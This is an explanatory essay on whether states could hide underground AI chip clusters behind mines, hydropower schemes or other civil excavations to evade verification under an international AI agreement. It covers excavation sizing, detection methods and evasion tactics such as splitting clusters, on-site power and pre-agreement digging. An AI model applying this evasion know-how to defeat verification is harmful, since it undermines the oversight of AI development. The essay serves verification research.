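# Civil Construction Projects as Cover for Underground AI Data Centers

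## What an underground AI cluster needs and what a cover project must explain

A cover project is a civil construction project, real or fake, that a state uses to explain an excavation made for another purpose. Mines, hydropower schemes, metros, road tunnels and civil-defense shelters all involve moving a lot of rock, so any of them might serve as cover. Researchers who study possible international agreements on artificial intelligence have taken up the idea because such an agreement would give states a reason to hide data centers full of AI chips.

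No agreement limiting AI is in force, though several groups have drafted one. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways to verify restraint.

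### Why an agreement depends on finding undeclared clusters

The draft agreements mostly work by controlling chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning the training of any AI model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation) and forbidding anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, a unit used to compare clusters built from different chips. An undeclared cluster is a large group of AI chips that a state has not reported under an agreement requiring it to.

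A single large cluster could quickly exceed the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 2 × 10²⁰ low-precision operations a second, based on the conversion in *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's database of large data centers. At half that rate, it would pass the limit in under three hours.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers and how long one side would have to respond if the other cheated. In the model, the country that is six months behind at first needs 12 months of secret work to catch a leader that has stopped. Both countries' computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so two years in, the same catch-up takes 5.7 months. With Gan's illustrative numbers, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive to sustain the agreement after about month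 19. Other inputs would move that date, but the mechanism behind it is more robust. The more computing a state can bring to a secret project, the less time its rival has to notice and respond.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, split enforcement into three jobs: stopping the misuse of monitored chips, steering new chips into monitored sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. They argue that the success of verification depends on the search for undeclared chips, because without it inspectors see only the computing that states choose to show. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) begins its catalog of 28 verification mechanisms with covert projects. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips through the supply chain than rely on spotting secret buildings, but a state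 would still need somewhere to house any chips it bought before the tracking began.

### Why a state might build underground

Large data centers are easy to spot from above. Epoch AI identifies them in satellite images by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. Koopmanschap and Barten say that even a 10 MW site stands out because it needs an array of cooling towers beside a fairly small building. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower.

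Rock hides the halls and whatever equipment fits underground with them. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, compared several places where a state might put a secret cluster. They judged underground sites, with the digging disguised as civil or mining work, to be easier than the seabed, mainly because technicians can reach the machines. They judged ordinary industrial buildings to be easier still, so secrecy alone is a rather weak reason to dig.

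Protection is another reason to put a data center underground, so an underground site is not proof of cheating. This reason has been stronger since March 1, 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centers in the Middle East. *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers* (Miller, 2026) reports that the strikes prompted the industry to discuss building underground. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) lists underground construction among the available defenses, and calls such measures costly. Some firms moved underground long ago. *Corporations dig deeper* (Jones, 2025) describes how Iron Mountain, a records-storage company, rents out 330,000 square feet of data center space in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania.

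### How large the excavation would be

The estimate starts with the cluster's power draw. Teague and colleagues put the draw of 100,000 H100 chips at about 70 MW. Processors, network cards, power supplies and switches bring the total to about 150 MW, and denser hardware could raise it to 200 MW. For floor space, Koopmanschap and Barten give roughly 2,000 square meters for a 10 MW facility, or 200 per megawatt. The remaining assumptions are that the halls are 10 meters high and that access tunnels and plant rooms, which hold transformers, pumps and cooling machinery, add 50% to their volume.

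| Step | 150 MW cluster | 1 GW cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Hall floor, at 200 m² per MW | 30,000 m² | 200,000 m² |
| Hall volume, at 10 m height | 300,000 m³ | 2,000,000 m³ |
| Plant rooms and access tunnels | 150,000 m³ | 1,000,000 m³ |
| Total | 450,000 m³ | 3,000,000 m³ |

These totals are a little low if the power figures cover only the computing hardware (IT power). Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other overhead bring a facility's total power to 20 to 50 percent above its IT power. Adding 20 percent gives 540,000 cubic meters for the smaller cluster and 3.6 million for the larger. The inputs support only rough estimates of about half a million and three to four million cubic meters.

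The weakest input is the floor area, which rests on one source, but the Colossus data center in Memphis supports it. Epoch AI puts the main building at 785,000 square feet (about 73,000 square meters), and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives the data center's expected capacity as 300 MW. That is about 240 square meters per megawatt. At that ratio, a 150 MW cluster would need roughly 550,000 cubic meters.

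Other sites have much more space per megawatt. The Federation's other case, a data center at Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, has an announced footprint of 100,000 square meters for 100 MW, five times the ratio in the table. The best comparison is Lefdal, a former mine on the Norwegian coast that now houses a data center. UBS says it could have 120,000 square meters of equipment space and more than 200 MW, or up to 600 square meters per megawatt. At that ratio, the same calculation gives about 1.35 million cubic meters for 150 MW.

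Lefdal is also a check on the other two assumptions. Its halls are 16 meters high, according to Data Centre Solutions' *Intelligent industrialisation of the data centre*, and the operator fills them with three-story structures, so the assumed 10 meters is modest. Baxtel's *Lefdal Underground Mine* describes an access road 1,300 meters long, 14 meters wide and 8.5 meters high. Its volume, about 155,000 cubic meters, would use up the whole allowance for tunnels and plant rooms in the 150 MW example. Half a million cubic meters is therefore compact by present standards. But Lefdal's builders took over an existing mine, and a state that had to cut every hall from solid rock would have more reason to keep the volume down.

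Denser racks, however, reduce the space needed. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a current Nvidia rack uses over 100 kW on about half a square meter of floor, compared with about 10 kW for an ordinary rack. At that density, the racks for 150 MW would cover only 750 square meters, and nearly all of the 30,000 square meters would go to aisles, pipes and electrical gear. Uptime Institute (2025) expects racks of 1 MW before the end of the decade. Packing the chips more tightly doesn't change the total heat or current, so the plant rooms shrink much less than the halls. If the hall floor in the 150 MW example fell by half and nothing else changed, the total volume would drop by a third, to 300,000 cubic meters.

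The power a cluster needs also depends on its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei Horinger, a site in Inner Mongolia that runs on Chinese chips, has 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of IT power. At that rate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 210 MW. They would need only about 85 MW at the efficiency of Colossus 2, a newer site in Memphis. A state cut off from the most efficient chips would have to excavate perhaps two and a half times as much for the same computing capacity.

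The 150 MW example is small compared with the leading clusters of late 2026. Epoch AI dates the first data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents to September 2024 and finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since. Colossus 2 now has 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, almost fifteen times as many, and uses 1,246 MW of IT power. The 1 GW example is close in power to the next-largest sites, Amazon's New Carlisle (1,037 MW) and Stargate Abilene (824 MW). The largest site under construction should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site that size would take up close to seven million cubic meters underground.

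A hidden cluster could be dangerous without matching the record, because an agreement would keep everyone else from advancing. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner, which roughly caps the size of a hidden cluster. The 1 GW example would use much of that stock.

### What a cover project has to account for

A cover project must first explain the volume of the excavation, so its stated purpose has to require a hole of about half a million cubic meters. The excavated rock must leave the site as spoil, broken material that takes up more room on the surface than it did in the ground.

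The cover project must also need a hole of the right shape. A computing cluster needs broad halls close together, because its chips constantly exchange data over short cables. Teague and colleagues give a reach of about 3 meters for copper links between racks and roughly 50 meters for the optical links to the first layer of switches. Several kilometers of narrow tunnel could have enough volume and still suit a cluster badly. Lefdal has a workable layout, with 75 chambers on six levels, averaging 100 meters deep and about 1,600 square meters each. The 150 MW example would fill about 19 chambers of this size, and the 1 GW example about 125. Engineers call such large halls caverns, and they call a horizontal or sloping tunnel that leads to them from the surface an adit.

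A cover project must also explain the site's power supply and cooling. When Lefdal raised its supply from 20 to 80 MW, it connected to the regional 132 kV network and put the transformers in separate halls inside the mountain, according to Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter expand power capacity with 60 MW*. Transformers can go underground, but the power still has to come from a grid line or a generating plant on the site. Nearly all of that power turns into heat that the site must remove, which Lefdal does with water from the fjord. Carrying away 150 MW with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius takes about 3.6 cubic meters of water a second, and 1 GW takes about 24.

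A cover project must also explain how the finished site behaves. After excavation, crews install lining, power, cooling and equipment, and the site then settles into a routine. Data centers draw a high load that varies little between day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten note that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do the same, so a flat load is evidence against the stated purpose only if that purpose should produce a different pattern. People and parts also keep arriving. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. If failures rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour, and many common repairs need a technician on site.

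Most of these observations prove little on their own. A checker looks for discriminating signs, which are observations much more likely if a site has a hidden purpose than if its stated purpose is true. These signs differ with the kind of cover.

In a sham project the civil purpose is a pretense. The mine sells no ore, or the tunnel never opens to traffic. The excavation's volume and shape may fit the cover story well enough, because the planners chose the story to match them. But the pretense has to last through years of operation, and the site's activity is most likely to expose it.

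A real project with extra halls is harder to judge. The mine or metro operates as announced, which accounts for the trucks, the power line and the workforce, and the cluster sits in caverns the project did not need. The evidence is more spoil than the published design would yield, or more power than the declared machinery could use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses a related problem, hidden rooms inside declared data centers, and suggests adapting the International Atomic Energy Agency's practice of checking a facility against its design information.

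In an openly declared double use, the state says from the start that the excavation serves two purposes, for instance a mine that also houses computers. A dual-use excavation is a tunnel or cavern that could serve both a civil purpose and a military or secret one, and many are innocent. Business Norway's *Lefdal Mine Datacenter* advertises the Norwegian site to customers, including its floor area and seawater cooling. The declaration already explains the halls, the power line and the warm water, so the state would only have to hide how many chips are inside. UBS described Lefdal when it had 10 MW installed in a mine with room for more than 200 MW. That gap gives a commercial operator space to grow, but under an agreement on AI, someone would have to go inside and count the chips.

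## The two views of whether a cover project would work

People who study AI verification disagree about whether a state could pass off an underground cluster as a civil construction project. Some think outsiders would notice the digging and accept the explanation. Others think a project that large would leave so many traces that the explanation would stop being credible within a few years. Most took these positions while writing about other topics, such as underwater data centers or chip tracking, so neither side has set out its full case in one place.

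### Why a cover might work

Teague and colleagues make the most direct claim, which is that underground sites dug under a civil or mining pretext would be better hiding places than the seabed. In their scenario, the site has its own power supply instead of a grid connection. They give this claim one sentence in their conclusion, with no source or calculation, because the rest of the paper is about the sea. The claim is also only a comparison, so a mine could be a better hiding place than the seabed and still be a bad one. Teague and colleagues themselves think that data centers on land may be easier to detect after construction.

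A cover project might work because the state doesn't need to hide the digging, as long as outsiders believe the false reason for it. Intelligence agencies already search for underground construction with geophysical instruments, such as ones that detect ground vibrations. Scher and Thiergart list this as a way to make secret underground data centers less likely, but they note that such methods may not, on their own, distinguish a data center from other underground construction. The note is a single line in a long table, and they have low confidence in most of the table's feasibility ratings. Still, the reasoning is sound, because crews use the same drills, explosives and trucks to cut a cavern for turbines as they do for computers.

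Koopmanschap and Barten offer the most careful analysis on this side, though they don't discuss cover projects. They examine how small a data center can get before each of the main detection methods stops working. For sites that nobody is trying to hide, satellites can detect data centers down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. That limit is based on a test of Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centers, which found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four of the smaller ones.

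Deliberate hiding makes detection methods much less effective. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and electricity records as only partly effective against a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and as ineffective against one with 10,000. They conclude that hidden clusters in this range cannot be ruled out, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Their ratings are judgments rather than measurements, and they acknowledge that active concealment has not been studied enough. Their conclusion also does not establish that a hidden cluster would probably stay hidden.

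A 10 MW cluster, at the lower end of that range, needs one-fifteenth the space of the 150 MW example, or about 30,000 cubic meters at the same ratio. Many more civil projects could account for a hole that size.

A state might also divide a large cluster among small sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100 chips each, all training one model. Each would draw about 6 MW, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and would need a hole of only about 18,000 cubic meters. For illustration, they suppose that splitting the work might cost 30 percent more than doing it in one place, which a government could afford. Each site would also need its own explanation, and if one failed, investigators would look harder at similar projects in the same country.

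Electricity records may not help much either, because many other sites also draw a steady load. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, some as large as 500 MW. A state could also avoid the grid by generating its own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, while 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 MW. They think a state could secretly set up that much power, though not easily. But a typical reactor turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so a site with its own reactor would have to get rid of about three times as much heat as the computers alone produce.

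Scher and Thiergart also expect power to become a weaker clue over time, because the computing that chips deliver per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. At that pace, the same computing would need about a quarter of the power after three years. This helps a cheating state only if it can get new chips, which would be the hardest to obtain under an agreement.

Finally, a state may have finished digging before the agreement began. Teague and colleagues note that satellites have nothing unusual to detect if a ship lays a submarine power cable before monitoring starts, or as part of what looks like ordinary commercial work. The same is true of a cavern. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if countries tracked every new chip from the factory onward, they would need to search for hidden clusters only once, when the agreement took effect. That search would have to cover old excavations as well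 as new ones, often without pictures of the construction.

### The suggestion about Beijing's military complex

The debate includes at least one real site, a military command center that China is building about 20 miles southwest of Beijing. According to Grey Dynamics' *China’s Military Ambition Seen in World’s Largest Command Center*, it covers 1,500 acres, and military experts expect it to replace the army's existing command center in the Western Hills. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could also shelter a secret data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do).

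Webster argues that the complex has plenty of room, shows signs of underground construction, and has an official purpose that explains the heavy security. A nearby lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. Webster also argues that a state would prefer one huge campus to several separate ones, because training slows down when chips have to communicate over long distances. Scher and Thiergart are less worried about this slowdown, as their example of 20 linked sites shows.

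In an article labeled as personal opinion, Webster reports finding no public evidence of large computing facilities at the complex, but describes the review as preliminary and non-specialist. Webster adds that a Chinese government committed to such a program would try to conceal the evidence. That is surely true, but it would be just as true of any large, guarded site, so it gives no reason to suspect this one.

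Having enough room for a 1 GW cluster is also weak evidence, because many military bases and industrial parks are big enough. The complex covers about six million square meters, and the cluster's halls would take up around 3 percent of that.

The lake may even count against the idea. Teague and colleagues calculated that a 150 MW cluster releasing its heat into calm water would warm the water by about 0.7 degrees Celsius if the heat spread through 35 meters of depth, and by about 2.4 degrees in summer, when only the top 10 meters mix. They compare this with natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5 degrees in the calmer parts of the ocean, and conclude that lakes and sheltered inlets are poor places to hide a cluster. Their calculation is for underwater computers, but an underground site that pumped its heat into a lake would add the same amount of energy. Webster has in mind hundreds of thousands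 of chips or more, which would produce even more heat. However, a command center also has computers, so a warm lake would not show what the computers were being used for.

A command center is also a very different cover from a mine or a metro. Nobody expects an army to publish its bunker designs or admit visitors, but a mine should sell ore and a metro should carry passengers, so outsiders have something to compare with the official story. Even if Webster were right about Beijing, that would not show that a civil project could work as cover.

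### Why outsiders might see through it

A state with a hidden cluster has to worry about many kinds of evidence at once. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) makes an early version of this argument. It describes ten ways to check an AI agreement, five of which need no permission from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. It calls these five "national technical means", an arms control term that usually refers only to a state's own satellites and other remote sensors. Wasil and colleagues name at least one way to evade each method, but they hope that the methods have different weaknesses, so that one catches what another misses.

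Some of the evasion methods also undermine each other. Wasil and colleagues list building underground as a way to evade satellites, and keeping the organization small as a way to reduce the risk from whistleblowers. Excavation takes a large crew, so a state that digs to avoid satellites gives up some of the protection of a small staff. Neither step conceals customs records for imported chips. Even so, Wasil and colleagues concede that detection methods used without a state's consent have limited power against a determined effort to hide, such as disguising data centers as power plants.

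*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, makes the most specific argument against hiding a cluster underground, but only in a footnote. A state that built underground, or disguised a data center as another kind of facility, would probably pay more and need more accomplices, any of whom might reveal the project. The footnote doesn't estimate how many accomplices it would need. Elsewhere the paper counts the people credited with well-known AI models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. Those lists probably leave out the people who build and maintain the data centers.

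But a cover project can employ many workers while few of them know the secret. A tunneler who believes the hall is for turbines has nothing to report. The people who could expose it are those who have seen the real drawings, installed the racks or worked on the models. The working paper recognizes that a state might restrict the secret to a small, closely watched group, and that automation could reduce the number of AI researchers it needs. Some people would still have to build and repair the site.

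The paper's main proposal is six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Satellite images, information from suppliers and inspections of suspected sites are among 15 supplements that the researchers consider too narrow or too easy to circumvent to rely on. They think inspectors guided by satellite images and public information would struggle to find well-hidden data centers with tight security.

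The working paper supports the view that a hidden cluster would be discovered, but mainly through the chips and the people. It gives little reason to expect that studying the excavation would reveal one. The technical layers also need years of work, since much of the equipment does not exist yet or has never been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it. Tracking chips from the factory onward would miss those already in circulation, unless their owners could show where they are.

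In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues put more weight on satellites and intelligence operations, which they think play a crucial part in stopping states from getting away with undeclared sites. They consider measures that depend on people less suited to supporting an agreement alone. The RAND paper takes nearly the opposite view, that a full whistleblower program could verify compliance by itself and satellites are a supplement. Both teams want to combine methods, but they would expect different ones to expose a cluster under a mine. Harack and colleagues focus mostly on how to check what declared data centers compute. They make only a general judgment about undeclared sites and do not work through a case like this one.

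Weak checks can still deter cheating if there are enough of them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies a rule that Aumann and Lindell developed in cryptography for cheaters who need to stay hidden. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the penalty for getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. A single successful check is enough to expose a cheating state, even if many others fail. The post is about monitoring AI chips, but the same reasoning applies to a tunnel.

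A better cover story could greatly improve a project's chance of staying undetected. Suppose, as a made-up example, that five independent checks each have a 5 percent chance per year of exposing the project. The project then has a 28 percent chance of staying undetected for five years. If a better cover story reduces each check's yearly chance to 1 percent, the project has a 78 percent chance.

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent, but a cover story can undermine that assumption. Satellite images, power data and supplier records come from different sources, yet a working mine could explain all of them, because it needs trucks, a power line, pumps and fans. Repeating a check may not add much either, because if this year's picture of a tunnel entrance shows nothing odd, next year's probably won't.

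Outsiders sometimes catch differences between an official account and what is on the ground. The Federation of American Scientists found that satellite images of data center sites did not always match the companies' announcements. Wasil and colleagues mention that the Open Nuclear Network used commercial images to spot new tunneling and drilling at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. Detecting a cover project would be somewhat different, because analysts would also have to decide whether a plausible civil explanation was false. In these two cases they only had to notice the activity, since the companies were building data centers openly and Lop Nur's purpose was already known.

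### The lack of a direct test

No published study appears to have tested how well analysts can tell a genuine civil excavation from one that conceals an AI cluster. Clymer's program comes closest to measuring this, but Koopmanschap and Barten use its results only for data centers that nobody has tried to hide. Even for ordinary data centers, by their count, Epoch AI has located only those that hold 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with secret sources and more staff would presumably do better.

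Teague and colleagues show what a fuller study might look like. They assessed whether a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could get the power, cooling and repairs it needed in one hiding place, then estimated what each kind of sensor would detect. A listening buoy would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 kilometers to detect the cluster. The heat from a 200 MW cluster would be indistinguishable from natural variation if the current were faster than about 0.17 meters a second. Construction and maintenance were much easier to detect than the cluster itself. Nobody seems to have published the same analysis for a mine, a hydropower cavern or a metro, even though Teague and colleagues consider underground sites the more likely route.

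Wasil and colleagues recommend a different test, a red-team exercise in which one group thinks of ways to hide a data center, another works out how to find it, and the first group then tries to evade those detection methods. Researchers could also test analysts on real tunnels. They could give the analysts the images and records that were available during construction, include a few projects that turned out to have a secret purpose, and count the mistakes. The sample would need plenty of innocent projects, because a method that flags every mine would find every cluster hidden in one but wouldn't help an inspector with a limited number of visits decide where to go.

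### Where the two views part

Much of the disagreement depends on five questions about evidence. The first to arise is whether the excavation fits the stated project. If a mine or power station would need about half a million cubic meters of broad caverns anyway, the amount of spoil gives outsiders no reason for doubt. But they can challenge the story before any computers arrive if the stated project would need only a few narrow tunnels. Scher and Thiergart's doubt about sensing matters most where the genuine project and the secret one would need similar excavations.

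People also disagree about how many later signs would distinguish a hidden data center from its cover. Those who expect a cover to fail point to years of power use, waste heat, deliveries and staffing that wouldn't suit the stated purpose, but a working mine would explain many of these.

There has been no direct test of how well outsiders can tell what an excavation is for, so past disputes over excavations are the best guide. False accusations matter as much as missed cases, and so does the base rate, the share of comparable projects that really have a hidden purpose. If one large excavation in a thousand hides something, and analysts wrongly suspect 1 percent of the rest, they will raise about ten false alarms for every real case.

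Contracts and machines might reveal a project's real purpose, but it is unclear how often. Teague and colleagues think they would be very useful for detecting underwater data centers, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables and perhaps 20 to 30 shipyards could build the hulls. A state building on land can choose from far more contractors, and an order for drills or fans looks the same whatever the tunnel is for. Orders for equipment that only a data center needs would be more revealing, if anyone outside the country could see them.

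An inspection might not settle whether a project hides a data center. Wasil and colleagues suggest challenge inspections, in which one party to an agreement can demand to see a suspected site at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The RAND working paper's doubts about inspections are mostly about finding the site. That is less of a problem with a cover project, because the state has announced the excavation and the entrance is known. Seeing every hall is harder, because the host could delay the visit or close off part of the site on grounds of safety or military secrecy. Teague and colleagues argue that a state that refused underwater monitoring would attract suspicion, as would a state that kept inspectors out of a mine. But a state might also refuse because it had an ordinary military secret there.

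## Mines and hydropower schemes as explanations

Mines and hydropower schemes move more rock than most other civil projects, often far from any town. Either could explain half a million cubic meters of spoil, but they leave very different spaces underground. Miners dig for ore and leave empty space as a by-product, while hydropower engineers dig to create the space and size most of it for the water that will pass through.

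### What miners dig

The largest mines are open pits, which miners dig down from the surface in steps, removing the waste rock that covers the ore. Bingham Canyon, a copper pit in Utah, has moved about 410,000 tonnes of rock a day, or roughly 157,000 cubic meters. At that rate, it would take three days to move the volume of rock excavated for the 150 MW example and 19 days for the 1 GW example. Nobody could expect to notice the extra rock on dumps of that size. But an open pit would not explain broad underground halls or the adits that lead to them, unless its owner is moving to underground mining, as Chile's state copper company did at Chuquicamata in 2019.

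Underground mining crews sink a shaft or drive a sloping tunnel, then cut level tunnels to the ore and extract it. How much open space remains depends on the method. At Kiruna in northern Sweden, miners blast the iron ore in slices and let the rock above collapse into the gap. They raised 26.9 million tonnes in 2018, close to 6 million cubic meters, but almost none of that volume became usable space. The open spaces at such a mine are its roads, workshops and crusher halls, which have a far smaller volume than the ore removed.

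Room-and-pillar mining suits flat beds of limestone, salt or coal. Miners cut a grid of rooms and leave pillars of rock to hold up the roof, so the halls stay open. SubTropolis, a limestone mine under Kansas City that is now an industrial park, has pillars 25 feet square with 40 feet between them, so the pillars take up (25/65)², or about 15 percent, of the area. The hall floor of the 150 MW example would fit in about 3.5 hectares of such a grid. The ceilings at SubTropolis are only about 5 meters high, half the height assumed in the example, but that is enough for one story of racks.

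### Waste rock and the need to sell something

Open-pit miners track the strip ratio, the tonnes of waste they remove for each tonne of ore. At a ratio of two, a pit that produces 10 million tonnes of ore also removes 20 million tonnes of waste. Underground mines usually produce much less waste than ore, because crews dig barren rock mainly to reach the deposit.

Extra halls in barren rock would therefore stand out more at an underground mine. If a mine produces a million tonnes of ore and 200,000 tonnes of waste a year, cutting the 150 MW example's roughly 1.2 million tonnes of rock over three years would roughly triple its annual waste. An outsider who knew the mine's output and could measure its dumps would have reason to ask where the extra rock came from. The same halls cut in a limestone bed would add no waste, because a limestone mine sells the rock it removes.

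For a supposed limestone mine, the evidence is in the sales. The limestone from the 150 MW example would fill about 39,000 trucks carrying 30 tonnes each, and someone would have to buy or store it. The same amount of gold ore, at 5 grams a tonne, would yield less than 6 tonnes of gold, so a gold mine's shipments would be tiny. But nearly all the rock would go through a mill and end up as fine waste in tailings ponds, so a gold mine without such ponds would be hard to believe.

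A mine has to keep shipping its product because the product justifies everything else on the site. People therefore ask what the mine sells when they hear a mining explanation like the one reported for Yamantau, a large underground site in Russia's Urals. Real mines can close for years when prices fall, so a pause in shipments is weak evidence of a cover story unless the site stays active during the pause.

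### What Lefdal had to add

Most underground data centers occupy existing caves, mines or shelters, according to Miller. The chambers at Lefdal, the former olivine mine in Norway, hold roughly 1.9 million cubic meters if all 120,000 square meters of floor have the 16-meter ceilings described earlier. The 150 MW example would take up about a quarter of that volume, but the compact version of the 1 GW example would not fit.

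DCD's *Data mining* (2025), a trade journalist's account of a visit, describes how the operators turned the chambers into a data center. The third level is 300 meters long and has 14 side halls, called streets, branching off a central avenue. The operators put up a separate 10 to 15 MW building for each data hall, and a new customer typically moves in about 12 months after signing a contract. The 150 MW example would need 10 to 15 such buildings.

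Electronic Design's *Mining for Data?* (2018) describes a simpler initial plan of 300 shipping containers full of computers, with up to 45 MW of cooling, or 150 kW per container. ABB, which supplied electrical equipment, describes containers parked in the old mine passages.

Power and cooling take up a lot of the space. One of the three levels in use holds only power and network equipment. On the third level, 12 heat exchangers pass heat from the computers' cooling water to cold water from the fjord. Each can handle 7.5 MW, so together they can handle 90 MW, and the level is designed for 80 MW of computing. At the same ratio, the 150 MW example would need about 23 heat exchangers and the 1 GW example would need 150.

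Lefdal's newer plans also give a better estimate of density. The operators plan 120 MW on the second level, 80 MW on the third and 200 MW on the fourth. If the 120,000 square meters cover all three levels, the mine will have about 300 square meters per megawatt, half the figure based on its earlier capacity. At that density, a 150 MW cluster would need about 675,000 cubic meters, which is closer to the worked example.

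Little of this is visible from outside. DCD found that the entrance blends into the rock face, and the operator reports no complaints from neighbors since the data center opened in 2017. By late 2025 it was using 80 MW. But the mine had closed before the computers were installed, as had the one at Boyers, Pennsylvania, which Iron Mountain took over after limestone mining ended there in the early 1950s. Neither site is evidence of how well a cluster would run near active blasting. Dust, vibration and water would all be problems, and the operator would probably have to seal off part of the mine.

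Reusing the halls of a closed mine produces no new spoil, but mining can no longer explain a bigger power line or a stream of trucks. Lefdal's owners announced openly that they were building a data center.

### What a hydropower scheme digs

A hydropower station makes electricity from falling water. Its power output is P = ηρgQH, where η is the efficiency, ρ the density of water, g the acceleration of gravity, Q the flow and H the height of the drop, or head. Anyone who knows the head and the planned output can therefore work out the flow, and from the flow roughly how wide the tunnels should be.

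Snowy 2.0, under construction in southeastern Australia, is a convenient example because its planning documents are public. It is a pumped storage scheme, which pumps water uphill when electricity is cheap and releases it to generate power when needed. *Snowy 2.0 Main Works* (2020), the assessment by the New South Wales Department of Planning, Industry and Environment, describes a 2,000 MW station linking two existing reservoirs through almost 30 kilometers of tunnels. The reservoirs differ in height by nearly 700 meters, so at 90 percent efficiency, full output needs about 330 cubic meters of water a second. In a tunnel 10 meters wide inside its lining, that water moves at about 4 meters a second, an ordinary speed for a power tunnel.

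The water leaves the upper reservoir through a headrace tunnel. Near the station it passes a surge shaft, an open column that absorbs the pressure wave when operators suddenly stop the flow. It then drops through steep pressure tunnels to the machine hall, or powerhouse cavern, about 800 meters underground. The hall holds the turbines and generators. A tailrace tunnel carries the water to the lower reservoir. The transformers have their own hall next to the machines, and separate tunnels bring in people, cables and air.

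The builders started exploratory works in early 2019, more than a year before the main scheme was approved. These works included a 2.5-kilometer tunnel toward the power station site, later used as the station's main access tunnel. The approval for the exploratory works alone allowed 685,000 cubic meters of spoil in temporary heaps, which is more than the 150 MW example would produce, even after allowing for rock to take up about 25 percent more room once broken.

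For the main works, crews blast adits, then launch tunnel boring machines from them to cut the long round tunnels. The *Snowy 2.0 Main Works Spoil Management Plan* (2025), by the builder FGJV, gives a diameter of about 11.6 meters for most of the machines. The halls have to be blasted because a boring machine can only cut a circle. Crews open the roof first, widen it to the sides, support it with bolts and sprayed concrete, and then dig down. Excavation of the two main halls began in June 2023, according to pv magazine Australia's *Breakthrough milestone for Snowy 2.0*. The first passage along the roof of the transformer hall took 77 blasts and produced about 17,000 cubic meters of rock. At that rate, the 150 MW example would take around 2,000 blasts, although crews can remove more rock per blast once the roof is safe.

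The finished machine hall will be 251 meters long and 52 meters high, and the transformer hall will be 223 meters long and 46 meters high. If they are about 30 and 20 meters wide, their combined volume will be roughly 600,000 cubic meters. Based on dimensions from Power Technology, the powerhouse, transformer cavern and surge chamber at Ertan, an older 3,300 MW station in China, total about 900,000 cubic meters. The LG-2 powerhouse in northern Quebec, which has 16 units of 333 MW, took 2.8 million cubic meters.

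Baihetan, on the Jinsha River in southwestern China, is much bigger. Its two underground powerhouses have a combined capacity of 16,000 MW, and each is 438 meters long, 34 meters wide and 88.7 meters high. According to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, the underground works involved 217 kilometers of tunnels and 25 million cubic meters of rock, and took about four years. At that average pace, the builders would have dug as much as the 1 GW example requires in six months. The powerhouses account for about a tenth of the volume, and most of the rest is tunnels.

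### Why the water limits where a hall makes sense

Designers of a hydropower station start with fixed reservoir levels and a route between the reservoirs that can vary only within limits. In a pumped storage scheme, the machines have to be well below the surface of the lower reservoir, because pumps that draw water upward at high speed form bubbles that damage the metal. The transformers have to be near the generators, which produce very large currents that would waste power in long conductors. A surge shaft belongs near the point where the headrace steepens. A large hall several hundred meters from all of these would have no obvious purpose.

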